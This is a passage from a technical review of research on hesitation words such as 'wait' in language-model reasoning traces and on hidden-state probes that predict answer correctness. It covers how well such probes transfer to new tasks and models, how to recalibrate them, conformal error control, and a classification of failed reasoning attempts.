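| Lowers its probability | 79% | +21% |
| Raises its probability | 61% | +45% |

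Only the drop to 61% is clearly larger than chance variation. Traces became longer in every case, even with the features that make "wait" less likely, so the length of the reasoning doesn't depend only on that word. The experiment shows that the hidden state before "wait" influences both the word and the text that follows. It doesn't test whether that state represents doubt about the answer, which would require comparing the features with the correctness of what the model had just written.

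One "wait" can also make another more likely. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) inserted a "wait" into each of 100 responses that had contained none, all from a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled Qwen. Over the next 20 positions, the probability of another "wait" rose a hundredfold. The absolute change may be small, since a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 is also hundredfold. But if each "wait" makes another more likely, five of them are weaker evidence of doubt than five independent signs would be.

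### How probable is "wait"?

Ding and colleagues also report that the model gave "wait" an average probability of 0.88 where it wrote the word, and call this overconfidence. They used the 100 responses with the most "wait"s, which probably raised the figure. Measuring only where the word appeared also raises the average. Suppose the model gives "wait" a probability of 0.9 at half of its paragraph openings and 0.1 at the other half. The average over all openings is 0.5, but nine out of ten "wait"s will come from the openings where the probability is 0.9, so the average where the word appears is 0.82.

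Hwang and colleagues avoided this bias by measuring the probability at every paragraph opening, including openings where the model wrote something else. For the 32B distilled Qwen, the probability averaged 15.4% in correct traces and 25.8% in incorrect ones. The two studies used models of very different sizes, so selection may not explain the whole gap.

Ding and colleagues' counts are also inconsistent. They report an average of 106 hesitation markers per response and say that "wait" makes up 37% of them, or about 39 per response. But they also report that the 100 responses with the most "wait"s contain only 492 in total, an average of fewer than five each. This makes the figure of 0.88 hard to interpret. That figure also describes the model's confidence in its next word, not in its answer.

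*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) as finding that "wait" tends to appear where the next token is uncertain, and that such words correlate weakly with better performance. In its own analysis of training data, several models also gave "wait" and "alternatively" a lower probability than other tokens, with higher entropy. The predictability of a hesitation word therefore varies with where it appears, from nearly certain to one of many options.

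### Do hesitation markers predict a wrong answer?

Hwang and colleagues compared the words that open paragraphs in correct and incorrect traces on 230 problems from AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and MATH-500. Each cell below gives a word's average probability in correct traces, then in incorrect ones. The paper's list for QwQ-32B does not include "wait".

| Word | 32B distilled Qwen | s1.1-32B | QwQ-32B |
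|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 15.4%, 25.8% | 8.2%, 10.5% | – |
| "Alternatively" | 3.7%, 9.0% | 10.3%, 18.4% | 7.8%, 17.8% |
| "Therefore" | 4.1%, 1.6% | 5.9%, 2.8% | 7.6%, 3.6% |

"Wait" and "alternatively" are associated with wrong answers, and "therefore" with right ones. The most predictive words were nearly the same in distilled models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, but differed more between models with different training. For example, "the" was more common in correct traces from the distilled Qwen but in incorrect traces from QwQ-32B. So a rule based on one model's vocabulary may fail on another model.

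The comparison pools easy and hard problems, so the markers could simply reflect difficulty. One of Hwang and colleagues' experiments compares attempts at the same problem. They sampled 32 attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and scored each attempt by the total probability of the words associated with right answers minus that of the words associated with wrong ones. They then dropped the 20% with the lowest scores and took a vote among the rest. QwQ-32B solved two more problems this way than with an ordinary majority vote, s1.1 solved one more, and the distilled Qwen solved no more. The words may carry some information about the attempt, but this test is too small to establish it.

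The same score has a correlation of 0.99 with the model's stated confidence for the distilled Qwen, but that figure probably comes from comparing averages for a few confidence levels, not individual traces. One of the rank correlations in the table is 0.8286, a value that six data points can produce, and two others are exactly 1. When Hwang and colleagues measured confidence by the average log-probability of each trace, the correlations were between 0.53 and 0.72.

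Ding and colleagues found twice as many hesitation markers in incorrect responses as in correct ones. This count depends on length, and failed attempts are often longer. If a model writes one marker every 60 tokens, a 6,000-token response will contain twice as many as a 3,000-token response. Hwang and colleagues averaged over paragraphs, which avoids this simple effect of length.

Kim and colleagues asked whether a model's reasoning is wrong when the model doubts it. They distinguish reactive correction, which follows a visible problem such as a contradiction, from proactive correction, where the model questions an earlier step without a visible problem. "Wait, these two results don't match" is reactive, and "Wait, is that correct?" is usually proactive. They used GPT-5 to classify the traces in which a model went wrong, corrected itself and reached the right answer. In four reasoning models,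 the correction was proactive in 22% to 35% of these traces. Ordinary models corrected themselves in fewer than 1% of responses, nearly always after a visible error.

Most proactive doubts, in which the model questioned its reasoning without a visible cause, were false alarms. The table shows how often the reasoning was wrong.

| Model | Share of doubts that were justified |
|---|---|
| 7B distilled Qwen | 37.3% |
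| 32B distilled Qwen | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.8% |

These figures beat chance only if the doubts are justified more often than the reasoning is wrong overall. A doubt that is justified 24% of the time is informative if the reasoning is wrong 10% of the time, but not if it is wrong 24% of the time. Stronger models may also score lower simply because they make fewer errors. Either way, a reader who took each doubt as a sign of an error would usually be mistaken. The checks can still be useful if they take little compute and rarely lead the model to abandon a right answer.

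### Blocking the words

Several groups have tested whether the markers matter by preventing a model from writing them. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) collected the common reflection words in QwQ-32B's traces, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and "maybe". Before the model chose each token, they set the scores of these words and their variants to a large negative number, so the model had to choose a different token.

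The table shows their results on AIME 2025, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 66.7% | 68.0% | −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 59.3% | 62.7% | −23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.7% | 64.4% | −14% |

With 30 problems and five runs, each accuracy has a standard error of about four points, so none of these changes is clearly different from zero. The reductions in length are larger and also appeared on the other mathematics tests. Blocking the words lowered accuracy more noticeably on image questions. The accuracy of Kimi-VL, a model that reasons about images, fell from 34.8% to 27.5% on the hardest of four benchmarks, while it wrote 60% fewer tokens.

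Blocking the words also hurt smaller models more. Wang and colleagues found that this lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters by more than 12 percentage points on AIME 2025. They attribute the larger drop to training, since these models learned to reason by imitating a larger one, while Qwen3-32B learned by reinforcement learning. Size could also explain the difference, because every imitating model they tested was smaller. So the title's claim that models don't need "wait" holds only for some models.

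Models can still check their work when hesitation and checking words are blocked. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-32B checked its solution twice without the words, whereas its original trace had gone through essentially the same algebra five times. When Kim and colleagues blocked nine markers in the 14B and 32B distilled Qwens, performance dropped by around 10%, but the traces show that the models found other ways to express doubt. These experiments measure the effect of removing a model's usual wording, so they may underestimate how much it depends on checking.

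Hwang and colleagues' results show that the choice of words matters too. When they blocked the five words most associated with each model's wrong answers, average accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3% for the 32B distilled Qwen and from 74.7% to 70.1% for QwQ-32B, but rose slightly for s1.1, from 70.2% to 71.2%. The drop for QwQ-32B seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' result, but the words blocked for that model were "this", "if", "in", "the" and "alternatively", and a model that cannot write "the" or "if" may do worse for reasons unrelated to hesitation.

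The token limit can also hide a loss of accuracy from blocking markers. Ding and colleagues allowed only 8,192 tokens per response, and the 1.5B model's responses to AIME 2024 problems averaged 7,410, so many probably reached the limit. Blocking the markers made responses about a third shorter. The average of the six published benchmark scores fell slightly, from 41.5 to 40.9. (The paper's own averages, 43.9 and 44.0, do not match the scores in its table.) The researchers also report that failures due to excessive reflection or truncation fell from 86% to 37%. Since overall accuracy hardly changed, other errors must have become more common. With a larger limit, shorter responses would have helped less, and blocking the markers might have lowered accuracy more.

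Ding and colleagues then trained the model to use the markers more selectively. During reinforcement learning, they sampled some attempts normally and some with the markers blocked. They gave extra reward to correct attempts without the markers, and an extra penalty to the markers themselves in incorrect attempts. The average score rose to 44.7, compared with 43.7 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and responses were 16% shorter than the original model's. Most of the gain in accuracy came from reinforcement learning itself, and perhaps one point came from the special treatment of the markers.

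### Adding doubt and training it away

Kim and colleagues also tried the opposite intervention. They took incorrect solutions by two base models, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, cut them after 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of the text, and let the models continue. In some runs they first inserted a short phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" or "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right." The phrases did not identify any error, and their exact wording made little difference, but inserting them led to a right answer in around 15% of cases. When they cut the solutions at 90% and inserted nothing, almost none reached a right answer.

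Every solution in this experiment was wrong, so inserting phrases that express doubt could only help. The same phrases might make some correct solutions wrong. A developer who doesn't know which solutions are right needs to know how often the phrases fix wrong solutions and how often they spoil correct ones. The experiment also didn't test a neutral phrase, such as "Okay, let's continue", so it can't rule out that some of the effect came from interrupting the model as it was about to finish.

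Kim and colleagues tried to remove expressions of doubt more thoroughly than blocking words would. They asked each model to solve problems without expressing uncertainty, then fine-tuned it on 800 of the correct solutions it produced. On AIME 2024, the 7B distilled Qwen fell from 50.0% to 30.0% and the 32B version from 80.0% to 43.3%, a loss of 11 problems out of 30. The models also made fewer proactive corrections. These results suggest that expressing doubt helps the models answer correctly, but the researchers compared each model only with its original version. Fine-tuning on 800 ordinary solutions to the same problems would show how much of the loss came from the missing doubt rather than from training on short or easy solutions.

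They explain these results by arguing that a model's internal uncertainty is "informationally inert" until it appears in the text, because the model generates each token from the text so far. This claim is too strong, because attention lets a model use what it computed at earlier tokens. An assessment that it never puts into words can therefore affect what it writes next. Even so, writing the doubt down may make a check more likely, as the inserted phrases suggest.

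The theory also includes a bound on how long the model takes to become nearly certain of an answer:

expected number of steps ≤ (H₀ − η) / (ρδ)

H₀ is the answer's initial entropy, η is the target entropy, ρ is the minimum chance of expressing doubt at each step, and δ is the minimum drop in entropy from each expression of doubt. With H₀ = 2, η = 0.1, ρ = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 950 steps. The bound depends mainly on the assumption that every expression of doubt reduces entropy by at least δ, which the false alarms make doubtful. Even if the bound holds, an answer with low entropy can be wrong.

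### Position, context and newer models

The results conflict less if "wait" has several functions. It can introduce a correction, start a routine check, open a new approach or repeat a pattern from earlier text. Three "wait"s may lead to the discovery of a sign error in one trace and follow a correct answer that never changes in another, so counting them would not distinguish the two traces. A better predictor would also include whether the model has already stated an answer, whether the next sentence identifies a specific error, and whether the forced answer then changes.

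This also explains how blocking the words can save many tokens in some models with little loss of accuracy. *First Try Matters* found that much of the checking after a first answer only confirms it, so a model can skip many "wait"s and still make the same corrections. Some models rely more on the few that do lead to corrections, which may be why the smaller Qwen3 models lost so much accuracy on hard problems.

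Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2025. Even the 2026 papers by Hwang and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues studied models such as the distilled Qwens, QwQ-32B and Qwen3. The best-supported finding on newer models is that markers continue after the answer has settled. Hwang and colleagues saw this in two models from 2025, and *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* extends it to gpt-oss-20b and to Gemma 4, which Google released in 2026. These studies used only the older models to test the markers' link with wrong answers, their false-alarm rates and the effects of blocking them. The predictive words change with a model's training, so anyone using them on a new model would need to measure them again.

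## Whether a probe works on other tasks and models

A developer usually trains a probe on problems with known answers, then uses it on problems whose answers nobody has checked. The new problems may be harder or come from another subject, and the developer may later switch to a newer model. Any of these changes can make the probe worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, worsen its calibration so that its probabilities are wrong, or both. Ranking and calibration often fail separately, so a good AUROC on new data doesn't show that a score of 0.9 still means a 90% chance of being right.

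### How ranking can survive when probabilities fail

Zhang and colleagues took probes trained on intermediate answers from one dataset and ran them on others. The table shows their results for the 8B distilled Llama, with AUROC first and calibration error (ECE) second. The column headings give the approximate share of right answers in each test set, calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

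| Trained on | GSM8K (71% right) | MATH (70%) | AIME (12%) | KnowLogic (45%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.08 | 0.69, 0.25 | 0.56, 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83, 0.04 | 0.84, 0.03 | 0.76, 0.28 | 0.63, 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77, 0.17 | 0.74, 0.19 | 0.81, 0.31 | 0.67, 0.07 |

Probes trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH, or the reverse, still ranked answers well and stayed calibrated. The AUROC of the probe trained on GSM8K fell to 0.56, close to chance, on the logic puzzles of KnowLogic. The probe trained on logic puzzles ranked AIME answers well, with an AUROC of 0.81, but its probabilities were off by 0.31 on average.

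The share of right answers probably explains much of that error. In the logic probe's training data, 44% of the answers were right, compared with about 12% in the AIME test. Suppose that right answers get the same spread of scores on both datasets, and so do wrong ones. The correct probability on the new data then follows from

new odds = old odds × (odds of a right answer in the new data / odds in the training data)

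The odds of a right answer are 0.79 in the training data and 0.14 on AIME, so the factor is about 0.17. A score of 0.60 should become 0.20, and a score of 0.85 should become 0.49. A developer who stopped the model at 0.85 would accept answers that were wrong about half the time. The order of the scores would not change, so neither would the AUROC.

The published figures fit this explanation. A calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between the average prediction and the share of right answers, so the logic probe's average prediction on AIME was at most about 0.43. If its predictions were too high throughout, the average was very close to 0.43, which is nearly the share of right answers in its training data. The MATH probe's predictions changed more. Its training answers were right 77% of the time, but its average prediction on AIME was at most 0.40. Its predictions reflected the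 lower chance of a right answer on AIME, but they were still too high.

A shift in the hidden states can have the same effect. If every hidden state in a new domain moves by the same vector *d*, a linear probe's total becomes

w · (h + d) + b = (w · h + b) + w · d

Every total changes by the same amount, w · d, so the ranking stays the same while the probabilities change. If that amount is 2, a probability of 0.50 becomes 0.88 and one of 0.12 becomes 0.50. Zhang and colleagues suggest that differences between domains explain the poor transfer, and a plot of the hidden states shows the logic puzzles clearly separated from the mathematics problems. But that separation doesn't necessarily hurt ranking, since the logic probe still ranked AIME answers well.

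In both cases, adding a constant to the probe's score before converting it to a probability would correct the error. This correction cannot help the GSM8K probe on logic puzzles, because that probe ranks answers poorly. Its calibration error of 0.10 looks fairly low only because its average prediction happened to be close to the share of right answers.

The difference between 0.81 and 0.76 in the AIME column could easily be chance, because the test had 323 answers from 30 problems and only about 38 of the answers were right. Zhang and colleagues also did not report a probe trained on AIME and tested on easier problems.

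### Results for other models vary widely

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on five more models, training new probes for each. The reported gains and losses are unreliable because they seem to use the 8B Llama's within-dataset scores as the baseline, but the transfer scores are still usable.

| Training and test data | Lowest AUROC of six models | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K to MATH | 0.74 | 0.90 |
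| MATH to GSM8K | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| GSM8K to KnowLogic | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| MATH to KnowLogic | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| KnowLogic to MATH | 0.73 | 0.89 |

The most worrying figure in the table is the 0.55 for QwQ-32B. A probe trained on competition problems was near chance on school word problems, although transfer within one subject should be easy. The same transfer gave at least 0.82 for the other five models. QwQ-32B is also the only one of the six that learned to reason by reinforcement learning instead of by imitating DeepSeek-R1, but we can't tell from one model whether this was the cause.

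For all six models, probes trained on logic puzzles and tested on MATH worked better than probes trained on MATH and tested on logic puzzles. This may be due more to the test data than to the probes, because correctness on logic puzzles is hard to predict even for a probe trained on them. For the 8B Llama, such a probe reached only 0.67, and the MATH probe reached 0.63, just 0.04 lower.

### From trivia to arithmetic

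Transferring to new kinds of questions is harder for probes that predict success from the prompt, before the model writes anything, because they have no answer to assess and must rely on what they learned from other questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained such a probe on trivia questions, then tested it on other subjects. It beat the better of their two comparison methods by 10 to 22 AUROC points on the birth years of notable people, 5 to 18 on which country a city is in, and 4 to 15 on Olympic medals. On GSM8K it was near chance, no matter how many trivia questions they trained it on.

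They conclude that correctness on facts and correctness in arithmetic may correspond to different directions in the hidden states. But the trivia probe also worked on simple sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", where it beat the comparison methods by 28 to 39 points, its largest lead on any dataset. It may do better on sums than on word problems because a sum's difficulty is visible in the question, while success on a word problem depends on several steps that the model has yet to take.

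One of the six models, the 32B distilled Qwen, is a reasoning model, but the researchers prompted it the same way as the others. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a trivia probe would work on a model that reasons at length before answering.

### Probabilities across seven datasets

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, moved prompt probes between seven datasets. Their target was the pass rate, estimated from 100 attempts per question, and they scored each prediction *s* by its squared distance from the pass rate μ:

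score = average of (s − μ)²

Yang and colleagues' score differs from the ordinary Brier score, which compares the prediction with the outcome of one attempt. If a model solves a question 70% of the time and the probe predicts 0.7, their score is 0, while the ordinary Brier score averages 0.21 because single outcomes vary. A constant prediction of 0.5 never scores worse than 0.25 on their measure.

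The table shows five of the datasets for gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model. The other two models, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, answered without a long trace. TriviaQA and SimpleQA both contain short factual questions, but SimpleQA is far harder.

| Trained on | TriviaQA (65% solved) | SimpleQA (4%) | GSM8K (96%) | MATH (96%) | AIME (69%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
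| SimpleQA | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| GSM8K | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| MATH | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| AIME | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The GSM8K probe's 0.86 on SimpleQA means it predicted near-certain success on questions the model almost never answers correctly. The SimpleQA probe made the opposite mistake on GSM8K. Each probe seems to have learned mainly how often the model succeeds on its own training set.

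Yang and colleagues conclude that probes generalize reasonably well within a domain and inconsistently outside it. Within-domain generalization holds in most cases for mathematics, but not for factual questions. The SimpleQA probe scored 0.57 on TriviaQA and did worse than always predicting 0.5 for all three models. The two datasets share a domain, but their very different pass rates seem to matter more.

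A probe can also score low without having transferred successfully. The TriviaQA probe scored 0.03 on GSM8K for gpt-oss-20b, but that model solves GSM8K problems 96% of the time, and predicting 0.96 for every problem would score 0.04 or better. For the other two models, the probe scored 0.14 and 0.24 on GSM8K, far worse than predicting a suitable constant. Yang and colleagues measured ranking only within datasets, so their study can't show whether the probes could still rank answers at all on a different dataset.

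The MATH probe transferred well to harder problems for two of three models. On 90 AIME problems, it scored 0.12 for Olmo and 0.08 for Qwen3-8B (lower is better), close to the 0.11 and 0.06 scored by probes trained on older AIME problems. For gpt-oss-20b it scored 0.25, worse than always predicting the average pass rate. A probe on the prompt might transfer less well when a long trace separates the question from the answer, but the evidence for this is one model on a small test.

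Training on more varied data helped against the worst failures. On SimpleQA, a probe trained on both TriviaQA and GSM8K scored 0.07 for gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.86 for the probe trained on GSM8K alone (lower is better). On MATH, the mixed probe did worse than the GSM8K probe for all three models in Yang and colleagues' table, although they name MATH as a dataset where mixing helps.

### Code generation

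Programs allow a different kind of check, because software can run them to see whether they work. In his master's thesis, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) predicted whether a program would pass all its tests, using four open-weight models and ten attempts at each problem. His probes, mostly boosted decision trees, used hidden states from the first or last token of the response, the first or last token of the code, or two of these together.

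He trained probes on either LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, or BigCodeBench, whose tasks require common Python libraries, and tested them on the other. The table gives the best AUROC across token positions.

| Model | LiveCodeBench only | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench only | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
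| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

Every transfer reduced accuracy to some extent, but no probe fell to chance. Three of the four probes trained on BigCodeBench did clearly better on LiveCodeBench than on their own benchmark, so AUROC depends heavily on how easy the test set is to rank. LiveCodeBench mixes easy, medium and hard problems. A probe on the first token of Qwen3-Coder's response already reached an AUROC of 0.86 there, which suggests that difficulty accounts for much of the signal that transfers.

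Smaller shifts between training and test tasks did less harm. Klassert trained probes without the BigCodeBench tasks that used one type of library, such as cryptography, then tested them on those tasks. Averaged over seven library types, AUROC fell by between 0.001 and 0.022, depending on the model. The transfer tables give only AUROCs, so they don't show whether the probes' probabilities stayed accurate.

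Some of these models write a reasoning trace before the program, but none of the probes used hidden states from the middle of the trace. Klassert also capped responses at 4,000 tokens and removed those that contained no program. This excluded half of Nemotron's responses on LiveCodeBench, often because the model had used up its tokens on reasoning. The results therefore leave out many of the long attempts in which a warning would have been useful.

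### Longer traces

None of these experiments varies trace length alone. Chunks are several times longer on AIME than on GSM8K, so moving a probe from GSM8K to AIME increases both the length of the reasoning and the difficulty of the problems. The probes in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, which estimate how far a model is through its trace, also became less reliable on long traces.

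Klassert tested whether a probe needs a fixed position by taking the hidden state from a random token. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, the AUROC was 0.90 for tokens from the very end of the response and 0.82 for tokens from anywhere after the code began. The training and test tokens came from the same range, so this shows that a probe can learn to work at varied positions, but not that a probe trained at the end of an answer would work in the middle of one.

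### Moving to another model

A probe trained on one model can't simply be used on another. The hidden states of the four models in Klassert's study have 2,048, 2,880, 2,688 and 5,120 numbers, so a probe trained on one has the wrong number of weights for the others. Even when two models have hidden states of the same size, training may have given the same direction a different meaning in each. Studies that cover several models train a new probe for each, so they test whether the method works again on each model.

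A probe usually works on other tasks and models, but it isn't always the best method. For Olmo and Qwen3-8B, Yang and colleagues' probe estimated pass rates better than the models' own stated confidence on all seven datasets. For gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence was better on five of the seven. The prompt told the model to reason about its uncertainty before giving a number, so gpt-oss-20b may have worked out part of the answer first. This reasoning also takes much more compute than a probe.

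How a developer runs the same model also matters. Klassert generated programs with one software library and computed the hidden states with another, and found small but significant differences in the token probabilities. Sampling settings seem to matter less. When Yang and colleagues cut Olmo's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, to a quarter of the recommended value, the probe's score on TriviaQA worsened from 0.11 to 0.13, and its score on GSM8K barely changed.

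### Controlling errors during use

A developer may care less about exact probabilities than about limiting mistakes. One way to do this is to collect *n* labelled cases and accept an answer only if its score reaches a threshold. Let R be the share of the labelled cases that are both accepted and wrong. The developer picks the lowest threshold at which R, and its value at every higher threshold, satisfies

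(n × R + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 labelled cases and a target α of 0.1, the threshold may let through at most nine wrong answers. The chance that the next case is accepted and wrong is then at most 10%. This method, called conformal risk control, works even if the probe's probabilities are very inaccurate.

The 10% error target is a share of all cases, including those the probe rejects. If the probe accepts 20 answers out of 100 and 10 of those 20 are wrong, the method has met its target even though half the accepted answers are wrong.

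The guarantee also assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that any of them was equally likely to be the new one. Changing the task breaks this assumption. A threshold set on MATH, where 70% of the 8B Llama's intermediate answers are right, therefore has no guarantee on AIME, where about 12% are right.

Updating the threshold during use removes the assumption, provided that someone finds out whether each accepted answer was right. After case *t*, the rule is

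θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η (eₜ − α)

Here θ is the threshold, η is the step size, and eₜ is 1 if the probe accepted a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, each accepted error raises the threshold by 0.045, and every other case lowers it by 0.005. Once the threshold passes 1 the probe accepts nothing, so it can't make further errors or climb much higher. Adding up the steps over *T* cases shows that

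average error ≤ α + (1 − θ₁ + η) / (ηT)

Starting from a threshold of 0.85, the limit is 0.14 after 100 cases and 0.104 after 1,000. This holds for any sequence of problems, including one that changes subject halfway through. But it limits only the average, so errors may cluster just after a change, before the threshold has adjusted. It also doesn't guarantee that the rule is useful. If the probe ranks answers at random on the new task, the rule may keep errors down mainly by rejecting most answers, including correct ones.

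A developer can use the same feedback to update the probe's weights, which could also improve its ranking. Updating the weights takes more labelled cases, and the bound above still depends on the threshold rule, not the weights.

### What the tests cover

| Kind of shift | Ranking | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Harder problems | Fell from 0.82 on GSM8K to 0.69 on AIME for the 8B Llama (Zhang and colleagues) | Often much too optimistic; errors of 0.25 to 0.31 on AIME |
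| New domain | From near chance (trivia to GSM8K) to good (logic puzzles to MATH) | Worst where success rates differ most (Yang and colleagues) |
| New benchmark, same domain | Code probes lost up to 0.13 (Klassert) | Good between GSM8K and MATH; very poor from SimpleQA to TriviaQA |
| Longer traces | Not separated from difficulty; progress probes weakened | Not separated from difficulty |
| Another model | Needs a new probe | Needs a new calibration |

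Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, nearly all released in 2024 or 2025. The largest model with a transfer result is DeepSeek-R1. Boppana and colleagues trained a probe on MMLU to predict which option the model would finally choose, not whether that option was right, and the probe was less accurate on GPQA Diamond than on MMLU.

The tasks studied are mathematics, logic puzzles, factual questions, multiple-choice exams and short programs. Software or another model can check all of their answers against a reference or a set of tests. An essay or a research plan has no reference answer or tests, and people may disagree about whether it is good, so it isn't clear what a correctness probe would predict. Agent tasks pose a different problem because the outcome also depends on tools and websites that the model doesn't control. Klassert suggests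 using probes to monitor the code that autonomous agents write, but his experiments cover single programs. These results give little reason to expect a probe trained on contest mathematics to work for an agent, or for a much larger model released in 2026.

### Before using a probe on a new task

Testing a probe on a new task starts with collecting a labelled sample from that task. If about 12% of answers are right, a sample of 100 independent answers gives that share to within roughly three percentage points (one standard error), which is enough to detect an error as large as those on AIME. The answers should come from many different problems rather than a few long traces.

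The developer can then recalibrate the probe. Adding a constant to its total needs the least data. Isotonic regression is more flexible, and maps old scores to new probabilities with a curve that never falls. Yang and colleagues tested isotonic regression on Qwen3-8B's own confidence. They asked the model whether it could answer each SimpleQA question, and used the probability of "Yes" as its confidence. The calibration error was 0.66, because the model's confidence averaged about 69% and it was right only 3% of the time. Isotonic regression cut the error to 0.02, but the rank correlation with the true pass rates stayed at −0.06, so the corrected scores still didn't help predict which questions the model would get right.

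For this reason, a test on new data should report ranking and calibration separately, along with the share of right answers. On GSM8K, the gpt-oss-20b probe had a squared error of 0.03 and a rank correlation of 0.23. On TriviaQA, the figures were 0.10 and 0.63. The TriviaQA probe is much better at choosing which questions to send to a stronger model, despite its larger error.

When the developer changes models, they have to train a new probe and repeat these checks. Labelling the training questions for a probe on the prompt may not take many attempts per question. Yang and colleagues got nearly the same results when they estimated each question's pass rate from 10 attempts instead of 100. The old probe may still work after an update to the same model or to the software that runs it, but the developer has to test it on a new labelled sample to find out whether a given score still corresponds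 to the same chance of a right answer.

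## Whether the signal can locate errors or improve reasoning

A developer can use a probe that works on a new task to identify answers that are probably wrong. To decide what to do about a wrong answer, the developer also needs to know whether another attempt might succeed and where the trace went wrong. It would be even more useful to improve the model's reasoning by changing its hidden states. Researchers have tried all three, with mostly negative results.

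### Three kinds of failed attempt

Subhnil and colleagues classify wrong traces by whether the model could still have reached the right answer. They start from the continuation value V_t, the probability that a continuation from step *t* ends correctly. The best reachable value is the highest continuation value at that step or any later step of the same trace:

V*_t = max V_t′ over all t′ ≥ t

Along a trace, V*_t can fall or stay level but never rise. Once it is 0.1 or lower, they treat the trace as unrecoverable. This gives three kinds of failure:

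- In a capability gap, V*_t is at most 0.1 from the start, so the model had little chance even with the bare problem.
- In a ruined trace (the paper's term is PIT), V*_t starts above 0.1 and drops to 0.1 or below at a later step, called the failing step here.
- In a near miss, V*_t stays above 0.1 to the end, although the answer is wrong.

Here is an invented ruined trace for 17 − 3 × (2 − 6), which equals 29.

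| Step | Text | V_t | V*_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (problem only) | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 2 − 6 = 4, and 3 × 4 = 12. | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 2 | Wait, 2 − 6 is −4, so the product is −12. | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | So this is 17 + (−12) = 5. | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | The answer is 5. | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The failing step is step 3. Step 1 also contains an error, but the model corrects it at step 2, so V*_t stays at 0.90. If the continuation values at steps 3 and 4 had been 0.4 and 0.3, the trace would be a near miss.

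V*_t depends on later steps, so someone following the attempt live can't always know it. After step 1, the text doesn't determine whether the model will notice its mistake. A probe on the prefix can therefore at best estimate V*_t. A probe on the finished trace doesn't have this problem.

Subhnil and colleagues applied the definitions to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using 144,000 traces per model on 35,854 hard mathematics problems. They sampled 8, or sometimes 16, continuations from each of about 60% of the steps in each wrong trace. Of the 8B model's 24,871 wrong traces, about 53% were capability gaps, 38% were ruined traces and 9% were near misses. The 4B model had a similar split, with 5% near misses.

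The original traces had a limit of 16,000 tokens, but the continuations had only 4,096, so some of the capability gaps may be problems the model can solve with a higher limit.

### Which failures a correctness probe misses

Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe on final labels, as most studies do. Its AUROC for predicting whether a trace was right was 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only 11 features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The researchers had decided in advance to count only a lead of at least 0.05, and the probe's was smaller. But adding the probe's score to the text features raised their AUROC by about 0.04.

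They then counted the wrong traces that the probe missed, meaning those that it had, at the final step, rated at least 50% likely to be right.

| Kind of failure | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| Ruined trace | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

The high miss rates are partly due to the cutoff. About 83% of the 8B model's traces were right, so a probe with no information about individual traces would score each one 0.83 and miss every failure. Raising the cutoff would catch more failures but also flag more correct answers. The difference between the kinds of failure is more informative. The 8B probe scored a random ruined trace higher than a random near miss 76% of the time. The gap in miss rates remained after the researchers controlled for trace length, problem difficulty, the position of the answer and V*₀, although it shrank to about four percentage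 points for the 4B model.

The probe may be more confident about ruined traces because it partly detects that the model has settled on an answer. Almost no continuations from the last step of a ruined trace reach the right answer, but some still do in a near miss, so there the model has not fully settled on the wrong answer. Subhnil and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the evidence that a model can settle on a wrong answer as firmly as on a right one.

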